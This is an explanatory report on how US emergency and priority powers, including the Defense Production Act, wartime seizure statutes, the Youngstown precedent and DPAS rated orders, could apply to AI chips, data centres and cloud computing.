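# Emergency and priority powers over computing resources

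## Compute and the kinds of emergency power

Emergency and priority powers let a state legally direct scarce goods and services instead of leaving them to the market. A government may put its orders ahead of other customers', divide up a supply, demand information from a company, take over its property or order it to stop an activity. In the United States, the main statute of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, among other things to move vaccine-related contracts ahead of other work. Governments could use the same kinds of power over the equipment that AI depends on.

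### What compute is and who holds it

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, many descended from graphics processors, which companies link together by the thousand in large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and argues that compute is the easiest for a government to act on. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which is easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find a building full of them, owners can lock users out, and engineers can measure how much work they do. Only a few firms can make the best ones. Because of these properties, powers written for goods such as steel and oil can give governments some control over AI.

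Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million of them. Nvidia designs and sells most of the chips. AMD is a smaller rival, Huawei is the main Chinese one, and Google and Amazon also design their own. The "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

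The companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, often do not own their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and its work on chip ownership.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | Main owners of the hardware |
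|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX |

The margins of error are wide (Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million), but even rough numbers support two conclusions. An order about the machines OpenAI uses would have to go mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which have contracts with OpenAI and many other customers. The five developers together used roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's stock, so a government that wanted compute for itself could find a great deal of it without taking any from them.

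Whether a government would need emergency powers to get compute depends on how scarce compute is. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to the company's growth, or its revenue, doubling the following year, but that its suppliers could support an increase of only about 70%. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026), the trade journalist Dylan Martin put the unfilled demand at more than $100 billion. Memory chips were the tightest bottleneck, and some buyers of complete systems faced waits of up to a year. Sales still kept rising, and in November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

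The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, by contrast, describes a sudden surplus. Both accounts may be right, since Nvidia was talking about systems its suppliers have yet to build, while the rental market deals in existing servers. Delivery times for new equipment also vary. One reseller told Martin that most vendors quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a system, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. A right to be served first is therefore valuable to buyers facing long waits for new systems, but adds very little for anyone who can rent idle servers the same day.

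### Training and inference

Developers use compute for training and inference, and emergency powers apply to the two differently. In training, a model learns from a large body of data. This produces the model weights, the set of numbers that make up the model. In inference, the finished model is run to answer requests, and a developer can run many copies at once.

A large training run is one long job on a big cluster of chips, usually packed close together because communication between distant chips wastes time. If a government ordered the owner to clear that cluster, the run would stop or be delayed, but the public would notice nothing that day. Inference is a live service, and OpenAI's products have around a billion users, so an order diverting a large part of its inference capacity would slow or cut off people in the middle of their work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found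 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

To stop a training run, officials have to find one developer and a small number of sites, but to stop the use of a finished model, they have to reach every place where someone has both the weights and the chips to run them, which may include other countries.

Research and training compete with inference for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, and that research and training took the larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce released models, so a ban on final runs alone would not have affected most of that year's research.

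### Six things a government can do

Suppose the Department of Defense wants 10,000 AI chips, but the manufacturer has already sold its output for months ahead. The government can give the department's order **priority**, which obliges the manufacturer to fill it before earlier orders. In the US, such an order carries a priority rating and is called a rated order. The department still pays for the chips, and the other customers get theirs later.

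Under **allocation**, the government decides how much of the total supply of a material, service or facility goes to each use. It might reserve a fifth of next quarter's output of AI memory chips for the armed forces and electricity grid operators, and leave the rest to ordinary buyers. An allocation can leave some buyers with no supply at all, whereas a priority rating changes one buyer's place in the queue.

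A **demand for information** requires companies to report facts without redirecting any chips. For example, the government might require every cloud company to report which customers rent more than a set number of chips at once. Of the six powers, this one disrupts a company's operations the least, though the answers may be commercially sensitive. Without them, officials will struggle to use any of the other powers well.

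Governments can also try to **dictate contract terms**. A developer may be willing to sell access to its model only if the buyer accepts certain limits on use. An order of this kind would make the developer supply the model to a military customer without those limits. The dispute is then over the terms of sale rather than which customer is served first.

In a **requisition**, the state takes private property, or the use of it, and compensates the owner. For example, it might take over a data centre for six months, run its own work there and pay the owner. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the federal government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

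A **halt order** requires someone to stop an activity, such as a developer who is partway through a training run. The chips stay in place under the same owner, and the order itself gives the government no computing capacity. The government may have no use for the compute and only want to delay the model.

A government might need several of these powers in one crisis. After a serious cyberattack, for instance, it might ask cloud companies what spare capacity they have and then place priority orders for some of it. Each step would need its own legal basis, because a statute that lets officials buy computing capacity ahead of other customers does not by itself let them seize it or forbid its use.

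### Where the authority comes from

A US President needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to do any of these things, however great the need. The Supreme Court enforced this rule in 1952 against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief of the armed forces but gives him no general authority over private industry at home, so in practice government lawyers look for a statute.

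A declaration of national emergency lets the President use powers that Congress has already written into other statutes for use only during an emergency. The declaration does not itself transfer property or order companies to do anything, and it gives the President no powers beyond those in the statutes. One of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President must specify which powers he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

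Some powers that people think of as emergency powers, such as the DPA's priority power, need no declaration. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that the President may currently use the priority power whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would confine it to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. Under present law, the government could put a priority rating on an order for AI chips when no such emergency exists, which the bill would prevent.

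The courts impose a further limit through the major questions doctrine. An agency or President who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress, and general or ambiguous words are not enough. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in 2022, and the justices disagreed about its reach in their later ruling on emergency tariffs.

### The Defense Production Act

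Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven titles. When it first renewed the Act, in 1953, it kept three titles and let the others expire, including the power to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The three remaining titles keep their original numbers.

- Title I covers priorities and allocations. It lets the President require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them first, and to follow government decisions on how to divide a supply.
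- Title III is about money. The government can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the production of things it considers essential to national defense.
- Title VII holds the definitions and a mixed set of other provisions. These include the power to demand information from industry and a procedure under which competing companies may make voluntary agreements with the government.

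Much of the recent activity has been under Title III, which lets the government pay companies instead of commanding them as it can under Title I. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. Congress had provided at least $13.1 billion since 2020, most of it for the pandemic.

The Act has always been temporary. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, sometimes late. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Lawyers at the firm Haynes Boone advise that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carry a rating. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date. The rest were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a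 stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026) extended them to 11 December 2026.

Nearly everything in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense", which covers far more than the armed forces. The U.S. Code defines it as programmes for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling and space, together with "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes the economy and public health. The efforts listed in the definition of homeland security all concern terrorism, so that term is narrower than it sounds.

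Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition" that lets administrations of both parties subsidise favoured industries. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported an example of such spending, new DPA money for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. But Congress also widened the definition, adding stockpiling in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. H.R. 7688 would give public health events more prominence.

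The definition of "national defense" does not mention AI, but the Act can still cover computing resources. Chips fit its definition of "materials", which includes components and products. A data centre fits "facilities", which covers almost any building other than farms, places of worship and private homes, along with services relating to its use. An order's purpose can be harder to fit within the Act. An order for cloud capacity to help a power company recover from a cyberattack would fall well within "national defense", as would one for chips for a weapons programme. If the aim were only to help a commercial developer finish its next model sooner, the government would have to connect that model to one of the listed programmes.

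## Wartime seizures of private industry

For its first three years, the Defense Production Act of 1950 also let the President requisition property. This power had precedents in both world wars, when the US government took over working businesses, sometimes a whole industry at a time, and later handed them back. If a President tried to take over a data centre today, government lawyers would turn to this history and to the few seizure statutes that remain from it.

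### The railways and the First World War

On 28 December 1917 President Wilson's government took possession of the country's railways. The US had been at war for almost nine months, freight was piling up, and the railways had labour trouble. Congress had authorised the takeover in a 1916 army spending law, which let the President take over transport systems in wartime. Wilson put his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. The government raised wages, changed how the railways operated, and kept control of them until 1 March 1920, more than fifteen months after the fighting ended. It also took over the telegraph and telephone lines in 1918.

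Justice Felix Frankfurter listed the railways and the other presidential seizures he could document in an appendix to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case. His entries for the First World War include several factories. The War Department took premises from a carpet maker in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge manufacturer to use, and property from a tea company in Hoboken for Remington Arms. When a Connecticut gun maker failed to perform its contract, the department seized the plant and had the American Can Company run it. These seizures are precedents for giving one company the use of another's property, as a government might do if it took a cluster of AI chips from a cloud company for a defence contractor.

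The railway power is still law, under the U.S. Code's *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. It covers "all or part of any system of transportation", and a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to apply it to a data center.

### Plant seizures in the Second World War

Frankfurter's list has about fifty entries for seizures over labour disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, and nine more by the end of 1946. Only eight seizures of the period had another cause. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) likewise puts the number of wartime labour seizures at more than four dozen. One entry can cover a great deal of property, as in October 1945, when a single order covered half the country's oil-refining capacity. The government held some machine shops in Toledo, Ohio, for two days, and a Midwestern railway for three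 and a half years.

Many seizures followed a strike at a plant with military orders. The President told a department to take possession, and the strikers went back to work. But the government also seized several plants where nobody had stopped work, including Hughes Tool in Houston. In these cases the employer had refused contract terms recommended by the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labour disputes, and the government put those terms into effect while it held the plant.

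President Roosevelt's early seizure orders often cited no statute. The orders for the three plants he seized before Pearl Harbor relied on the companies' government contracts and on property the government already owned inside the plants. Congress gave him a broader legal basis after nearly 500,000 coal miners struck in the spring of 1943. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, Roosevelt vetoed the bill because he thought it would provoke more strikes, and Congress overrode him. The Smith–Connally Act let the President seize plants that made anything useful to the war if a labour dispute threatened production. He had to return a plant within 60 days after production recovered.

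The eight other cases are closer to the disputes a government might have with an AI company. Most involved bad management or late deliveries. One, at an explosives maker, involved $1.4 million in overpayments to procurement officers, presumably bribes. Lord Manufacturing, in Pennsylvania, refused to supply the Navy at prices the Navy Secretary had set, and Navy appointees ran the company until the war ended.

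### Who ran the seized plants

When the government seized companies over labour disputes, it usually left the existing managers in place. Roosevelt used a stock clause that told the Secretary of War to let management continue "to the maximum degree possible". Truman's 1952 order seizing the steel mills also kept management in place, and the Commerce Secretary named the company presidents "operating managers for the United States". The companies could still collect money in their own names and pay dividends. Truman's earlier railway order, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1948), which the Truman Library reproduces, limited the government's possession to property used in running the transport systems.

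When a company's managers were the problem, the government replaced them. Navy appointees ran a safe and lock company in Pennsylvania, and the Todd Shipyard company ran a competitor's yard in Los Angeles. Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker, got a new board and new officers, and the government gave up control after about a month.

Replacing managers did not always work. Air Associates, an aircraft parts company in New Jersey, refused to cooperate with federal mediators after its workers elected a union in 1941, and strikes delayed its deliveries. An Air Forces colonel took possession on 31 October. The official history *The Army and Industrial Manpower* reports that production soon returned to normal. The War Department arranged advance payments to support the company's finances, and the board replaced the management under pressure from the department. The company signed a union contract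 on 26 December, and the Army left three days later. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it improved only when the old management regained control in April 1942.

The Army had the buildings, the machines and a willing workforce, but these were not enough to fix the business permanently. This is only one small company, so the case cannot establish how much managers matter. A GPU cluster (a group of linked graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) also depends on engineers, software and access credentials, which a government would not get by seizing the building.

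### Montgomery Ward, from order to return

The most disputed seizure of the war was that of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and store retailer with 600 stores and 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1943 he refused to renew the contract with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse, then ignored orders from the War Labor Board. The workers struck on 12 April 1944.

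The Smith–Connally Act covered plants equipped for "the manufacture, production, or mining" of useful articles, and Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that selling goods to the public was none of these. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that one of the company's divisions made aircraft parts and that farmers across the country depended on its supplies. The company had also obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce goods and had promoted itself as essential to the war effort. Biddle implied that the company could not claim to be essential only when that benefited it. An AI company that seeks special access to chips or electricity on national security grounds would give the government the same argument.

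Roosevelt signed the order on 25 April. Officials went to Avery's office the next day, and a US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers later joined them. Avery refused to leave, and on 27 April two soldiers carried him out of the building. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal on their front pages. A Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The seizure also achieved little, since Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government withdrew on 9 May.

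Roosevelt had a stronger legal basis for seizing Hummer Manufacturing, a division of the company with a factory in Springfield, Illinois. In his May 1944 order, published by the American Presidency Project as *Executive Order 9443*, he found that the plant was equipped to make articles required for the war effort, which met the Smith–Connally standard. The War Department kept the factory until July 1945.

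After another strike, in Detroit, Roosevelt seized the company's operations in nine cities on 27 December 1944. The government sued the next day for a declaration that its possession was lawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), ruled for the company. A divided appeals court reversed that decision, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. Avery's lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government returned everything at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, after the war had ended. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling and had the case dismissed as moot. That left no binding answer on whether a business that makes nothing can be engaged in "production", a question that would matter to the owner of a data centre.

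### What remains of the power

The Smith–Connally Act's seizure power expired at the end of 1946. Title II of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, would have suited AI hardware far better because it let the President requisition equipment, which plainly includes a rack of GPUs. It also covered supplies, parts and materials, along with the facilities needed to make or operate them. The President first had to find that the defence need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that he had exhausted other reasonable ways of getting the property. Congress let the title expire in 1953, together with the Act's powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and consumer credit, as the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes.

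Three older provisions for seizing plants are still in force.

| Provision | When it applies | What must happen first | What the President may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816, from 1948 | War or peace | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882, descended from a 1916 law | War, or when war is imminent | A company refuses to give an order precedence, make what the government ordered, or sell at a reasonable price | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies |
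| 50 U.S.C. 82, from 1917 | War | Nothing, under its broadest clause | Any "factory", or part of one |

Only section 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, applies in peacetime. Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the President must notify the Armed Services Committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can pass a resolution against it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house cannot veto executive action by itself, so the resolution may have no force, though the waiting period might survive. The company must then put the order ahead of all others. If it fails to do so, the President can take immediate possession of its facilities and run them to produce what he ordered. An executive who wilfully refuses can go to prison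 for up to three years, a penalty that may persuade most companies to comply well before any seizure.

The Commerce Secretary can place orders for industrial goods under all three provisions, but a 1991 executive order left the decision to seize with the President.

A factory that makes chips or assembles servers could fall under any of these laws. A data centre is harder to fit. It easily counts as a "facility" under section 3816, but the facility must be able to produce the "articles or materials" in the order, and running calculations for a customer looks like a service. Section 3816 does not mention services, although the Defense Production Act expressly covers them.

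The government could try ordering a model instead of computing time. Model weights are a finished product that a developer can deliver, so a version built for the military might count as an article. The appeals court's broad reading of "production" in the Montgomery Ward case would offer some support, though not as a precedent. Even if this worked, ownership would be an obstacle. If OpenAI refused the order, section 3816 would let the President take a facility "of such person", but most of the machines OpenAI uses belong to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which would not have refused anything. The government might argue that OpenAI's rented capacity is enough to make a data centre its facility. Google and Meta could not raise this objection because they own the hardware their AI laboratories use.

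Section 4882 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, is a worse fit because it refers to plants that "manufacture". Section 82 looks more promising for the government. It defines a factory to include any "building used for manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". Read literally, "any process" could include processing data. But judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and these words all concern physical work, in a law about ships and war material. If the government won that argument, it could requisition the data centre without first placing an order or having a contract with the owner.

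A seizure under section 82 would require a "time of war". Congress last declared war in 1942, and section 82 does not define the phrase, so the government and the owner could dispute whether undeclared hostilities count. In peacetime, no surviving plant-seizure statute clearly lets a President take a data centre for its computing capacity.

### *Youngstown* and a seized GPU cluster

A President might then claim that he needs no statute. Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Title II and section 3816 were both in force, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Its lawyers called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" and relied instead on the President's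 constitutional powers. Waxman and Weitzman found that the lawyers had copied most of that argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Truman's position as commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Black also noted that in 1947 Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour emergencies, and had voted the idea down.

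Lawyers today rely even more on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest. Suppose the country is at war, a server manufacturer refuses an army order and the President takes its plant under section 4882. The owner would have little hope of stopping him. The seizure of a GPU cluster under section 82 would belong here too, if the courts agreed that a data centre is a "factory".
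- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may then depend more on events than on legal theory. Government lawyers would try to place a peacetime seizure of a GPU cluster in this category, on the argument that the Congress of 1948 had never heard of cloud computing and cannot have meant to forbid anything about it.
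- When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here. Congress had already set out its own procedures for taking industrial property, and Truman had used none of them.

If the President seized a GPU cluster in peacetime, the courts would probably strike down the seizure, as the Supreme Court did when Truman seized the steel mills. The government could correctly reply that Congress did not forbid requisition when it let Title II expire. But Congress has kept other seizure powers and attached conditions to them, and Jackson thought that laws of this kind meant Congress had not left the subject "an open field". The case against the President would be stronger if he had placed a large order under section 3816 and then seized the cluster without waiting the 60 days. Leaving the cloud company's staff in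 charge would not make the seizure lawful, since Truman lost even though he had left the steel managers in charge.

Even a successful court challenge takes time. A district judge ruled for the steel companies on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until 2 June. By then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. If a President wanted a computing cluster for 90 days and the courts moved at the same pace, he could use it for more than half that time before losing the case.

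### What the government would have to pay

Justice William Douglas, who also wrote separately in *Youngstown*, argued that a seizure is a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment even if it lasts "only for a week or a month". The government has to pay for the time it holds the property. Since only Congress can raise the money, Douglas thought only Congress could authorise the seizure. He cited two earlier Supreme Court decisions on temporary takings.

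In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had taken part of a Chicago warehouse that the company held on a long lease. The government wanted to pay a proportionate share of the long-term rent for empty space. The Court held that General Motors could claim the market price a short-term occupier would pay such a tenant, and that the cost of moving out could count towards that price. An AI developer with a multi-year contract for a cluster is in a similar position. If the government took the cluster for three months, the developer could argue for the short-term market price, even if its contract had locked in a lower one.

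*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) arose from the coal mine seizures of 1943. The government had left the company's managers in place and argued that its control was too slight to count as a taking. The Court disagreed by five votes to four and made the government cover an operating loss from the period. Four of the five justices reasoned that a government that takes over a business also takes on its losses. The fifth, Stanley Reed, based his vote more narrowly on the loss caused by a wage increase that the government had required. If officials seized a running AI service and lost money on it, the owner could argue for recovering that loss in addition to any rent.

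Suppose the government lawfully takes 100,000 GPUs for 90 days and the courts treat the hourly rental price as fair compensation. That is 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million GPU-hours, so the government owes $432 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, or $648 million at $3. Every ten cents on the price adds $21.6 million, so both sides would have good reason to hire valuation experts. Those experts could honestly disagree by a wide margin, because the price depends on the type of chip, the length of the rental and the week it is checked.

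The statute would determine how soon the owner was paid. Under section 82, the President sets the compensation, and an owner who rejects his figure receives half of it and can sue for the rest. If the President offered $432 million, the owner would receive $216 million up front. Under Title II, the owner would have received three quarters, or $324 million. Section 3816 provides for "fair and just compensation" as rental but does not require an advance.

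The owner might lose more from the disruption to its business than from lost rent. A developer that had to abandon a training run could fall three months behind its competitors, but courts generally award the value of the property taken, not everything the owner might have earned with it. An owner could be worse off if the government seized its property without authority from Congress. In *Youngstown*, the Court observed that its earlier cases cast doubt on whether such an owner could recover any compensation. That was one reason it ruled on the seizure immediately instead of telling the steel companies to sue for damages later. A cloud company in the same position would be wise to seek an injunction on the first day.

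## How a priority rating would work for chips and cloud services

In peacetime, a President can use section 101 of the DPA to order computing time from a data centre's owner and require the owner to serve the government first. The owner keeps the building, the chips and the staff, and charges its usual price. The President has no clear peacetime power to take over the data centre itself. For most industrial goods and services, the President has delegated the section 101 power to the Commerce Department, which runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS).

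The DPAS excludes some things that a data centre needs, including energy and certain communications services. The Energy Department has long applied separate priority rules for energy, and in December 2026 the Interior Department gained its own version, the *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026). The DPAS appears to cover cloud computing itself, since it defines "services" to include any effort needed for a national defense programme.

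### Who can rate an order

Under the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate for national defense before anyone can rate an order for it. An agency with authority from Commerce can then place the rating. The Defense Department can rate orders for military programmes, the Energy Department for atomic and domestic energy programmes, and Homeland Security for emergency response and the protection of critical infrastructure. A science agency that wanted chips for university researchers would have to ask Commerce.

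A company can rate an order only if it is buying what it needs to fill a rated order it has already received, or if the government has given it permission. An AI developer therefore cannot get chips from Nvidia ahead of other customers just by declaring that its next model is vital to the country.

Each approved programme has a symbol. None of the symbols is specifically for AI or cloud computing, but several would fit. A7 covers military electronic and communications equipment, and N7 covers the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A supercomputer for a nuclear weapons laboratory could probably use E2, for the operations of the atomic energy programme. The symbol does not affect an order's place in the queue. That depends on the two letters in front of it:

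- **DO** orders go ahead of all unrated orders, and rank equally with one another.
- **DX** orders go ahead of both DO and unrated orders, and also rank equally with one another.

Commerce can override both with a directive, an instruction to a particular company to do something or stop doing it.

A rated order must show its rating and symbol (DO-A7, for example), be signed by someone authorised to place it, and state that it is certified for national defense use. It also needs a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count as one. If an agency buys cloud services under a framework contract with no dates, each order under that contract must have its own date. Each order counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it, even if the framework contract is older.

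### When a supplier can refuse

A supplier must generally accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other commitments. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. A working day is any day the supplier is open for business, so a cloud company that never closes might have to count weekends. In an emergency, the order can set a limit as short as six hours if a disaster has happened, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

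The regulation lists the exceptions. In some cases the supplier must reject the order as written, and in others it may choose.

| Situation | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| It cannot deliver by the date requested | Must reject, and offer the earliest date it can meet |
| A DO order would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted | Must reject, and offer the earliest date it can meet |
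| A DX order would interfere with a DX order it has already accepted | Must reject, and offer the earliest date it can meet |
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | May reject |
| It does not sell the item or perform the service | May reject |
| It makes or provides the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in two years | May reject |
| The buyer makes the same item or performs the same service, and is not the US government | May reject |
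| Filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the same statutes | May reject |

The regulation does not let a supplier reject a rated order on the grounds that it has sold all its capacity to unrated customers. The supplier can still meet the government's date by making those customers wait.

The exception for own use could protect a company that builds clusters solely for its own AI work. But once the company rents out spare capacity, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. A firm that had rented out 50,000 of its million accelerators (specialised AI chips) would not have to offer the government the other 950,000.

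The rules also apply to deliveries between divisions of the same company, so a cloud company cannot protect its in-house AI laboratory by calling the laboratory's use internal. If Google's cloud business received a DO order, it might have to take machines away from Google DeepMind to fill it.

The exception for regular terms of sale may cause the most trouble in AI, because developers' standard terms often restrict what customers can do with a model. It is less of a problem for plain computing time. The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms.

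### Two rated orders for the same cluster

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 accelerators and has promised all of them to commercial customers for the spring. In early January the Defense Department sends it a DO order for 3,000 of them from 1 March to 31 May. Later that month, after accepting the DO order, the company receives a DX order for 8,000 over the same three months.

The company could not refuse the DO order, because it conflicted only with unrated orders. It had to take 3,000 accelerators from the unrated customers. The regulation does not rank these customers against one another, so the company could have cut each one's allocation by 30% or dropped one large customer. If the Defense Department needed 3,000 linked chips for a training run, dropping one customer that already had a cluster of that size would probably have been easiest.

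The company must accept the DX order too, because it can reject a DX order for conflicting with an earlier DX order but not for conflicting with a DO order. The DX customer gets its 8,000 accelerators, and the other 2,000 go to the DO customer, which still ranks above every commercial customer.

| | DX customer | DO customer | Commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either order | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
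| After the DO order | 0 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| After the DX order | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The DO customer is now 1,000 accelerators short. The company must tell the customer immediately, explain why and give a new date. If it does this by phone, it must confirm in writing within one working day. Either party can then ask officials to help resolve the problem, which is called "special priorities assistance". Commerce might find that the DX programme does not need all 8,000 chips at once. It could also issue a directive that splits the cluster differently, because a directive outranks even a DX order.

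If the second order had also been rated DO, the company would have had to reject it for 1 March, since it would interfere with the first DO order, and offer to start it in June. The agency could then have placed a smaller order for the 7,000 accelerators that commercial customers still had. If a supplier accepts two orders of equal rank and only later discovers a conflict, it fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If the dates are the same, it starts with the order it received first.

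A supplier has to change its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet a rated order's date. If the DX order had been for June to August, the DO customer would have kept all its 3,000 accelerators through May.

### When the rating reaches the chipmaker

The cloud company might try to rent the missing 1,000 accelerators from a competitor. The rules on placing orders, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require a company to use rated orders for services it needs to fill a rated order. But the competitor may refuse, because the cloud company performs the same service itself. The Defense Department would do better to place its own rated order with the competitor, since that exception does not apply to the US government.

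The company could also buy more accelerators. The rules for these purchases treat a cloud service differently from a shipment of hardware. When a manufacturer builds servers for the Defense Department, the accelerators physically become part of the product. The manufacturer must therefore put the same rating on its order for them, and the chipmaker must put it on its own orders for memory and other parts. In the regulation's example, the maker of a navigation system with a DO-A3 rating must use DO-A3 to buy the semiconductors. Companies need not rate orders below $125,000 or half of a federal purchasing threshold, whichever is more, provided they can get delivery in time without a rating.

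A cloud company's accelerators stay in its data centre and provide a service. The regulation classes capital equipment used for "furnishing services" as production equipment if each unit costs at least $2,500 and should last more than a year, and an AI accelerator easily meets both tests. The rating on a cloud contract does not automatically extend to production equipment, so the cloud company would need specific permission from the Defense Department or the Commerce Department. The eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* also lists "computers when not used as production items" among the things for which a company can request this permission.

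The government could give permission quickly, but because permission is required, a rated cloud order would mostly redistribute existing machines. A rated order for servers would reach the chipmaker much more directly.

Suppose the cloud company gets permission and places a DO order for 1,000 accelerators, the number it needs. It may not use the rating to buy more. The chipmaker has 15 working days to answer. It must schedule the order ahead of its unrated customers if that is the only way to meet the date, even if this means diverting accelerators that are ready to ship to someone else. It must then pass the DO rating on to its own suppliers. In 2024 Commerce changed "items" to "industrial resources" in the rule on passing ratings down, according to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). That term expressly includes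 services and facilities, so a firm that packages or tests chips for the chipmaker would also be covered.

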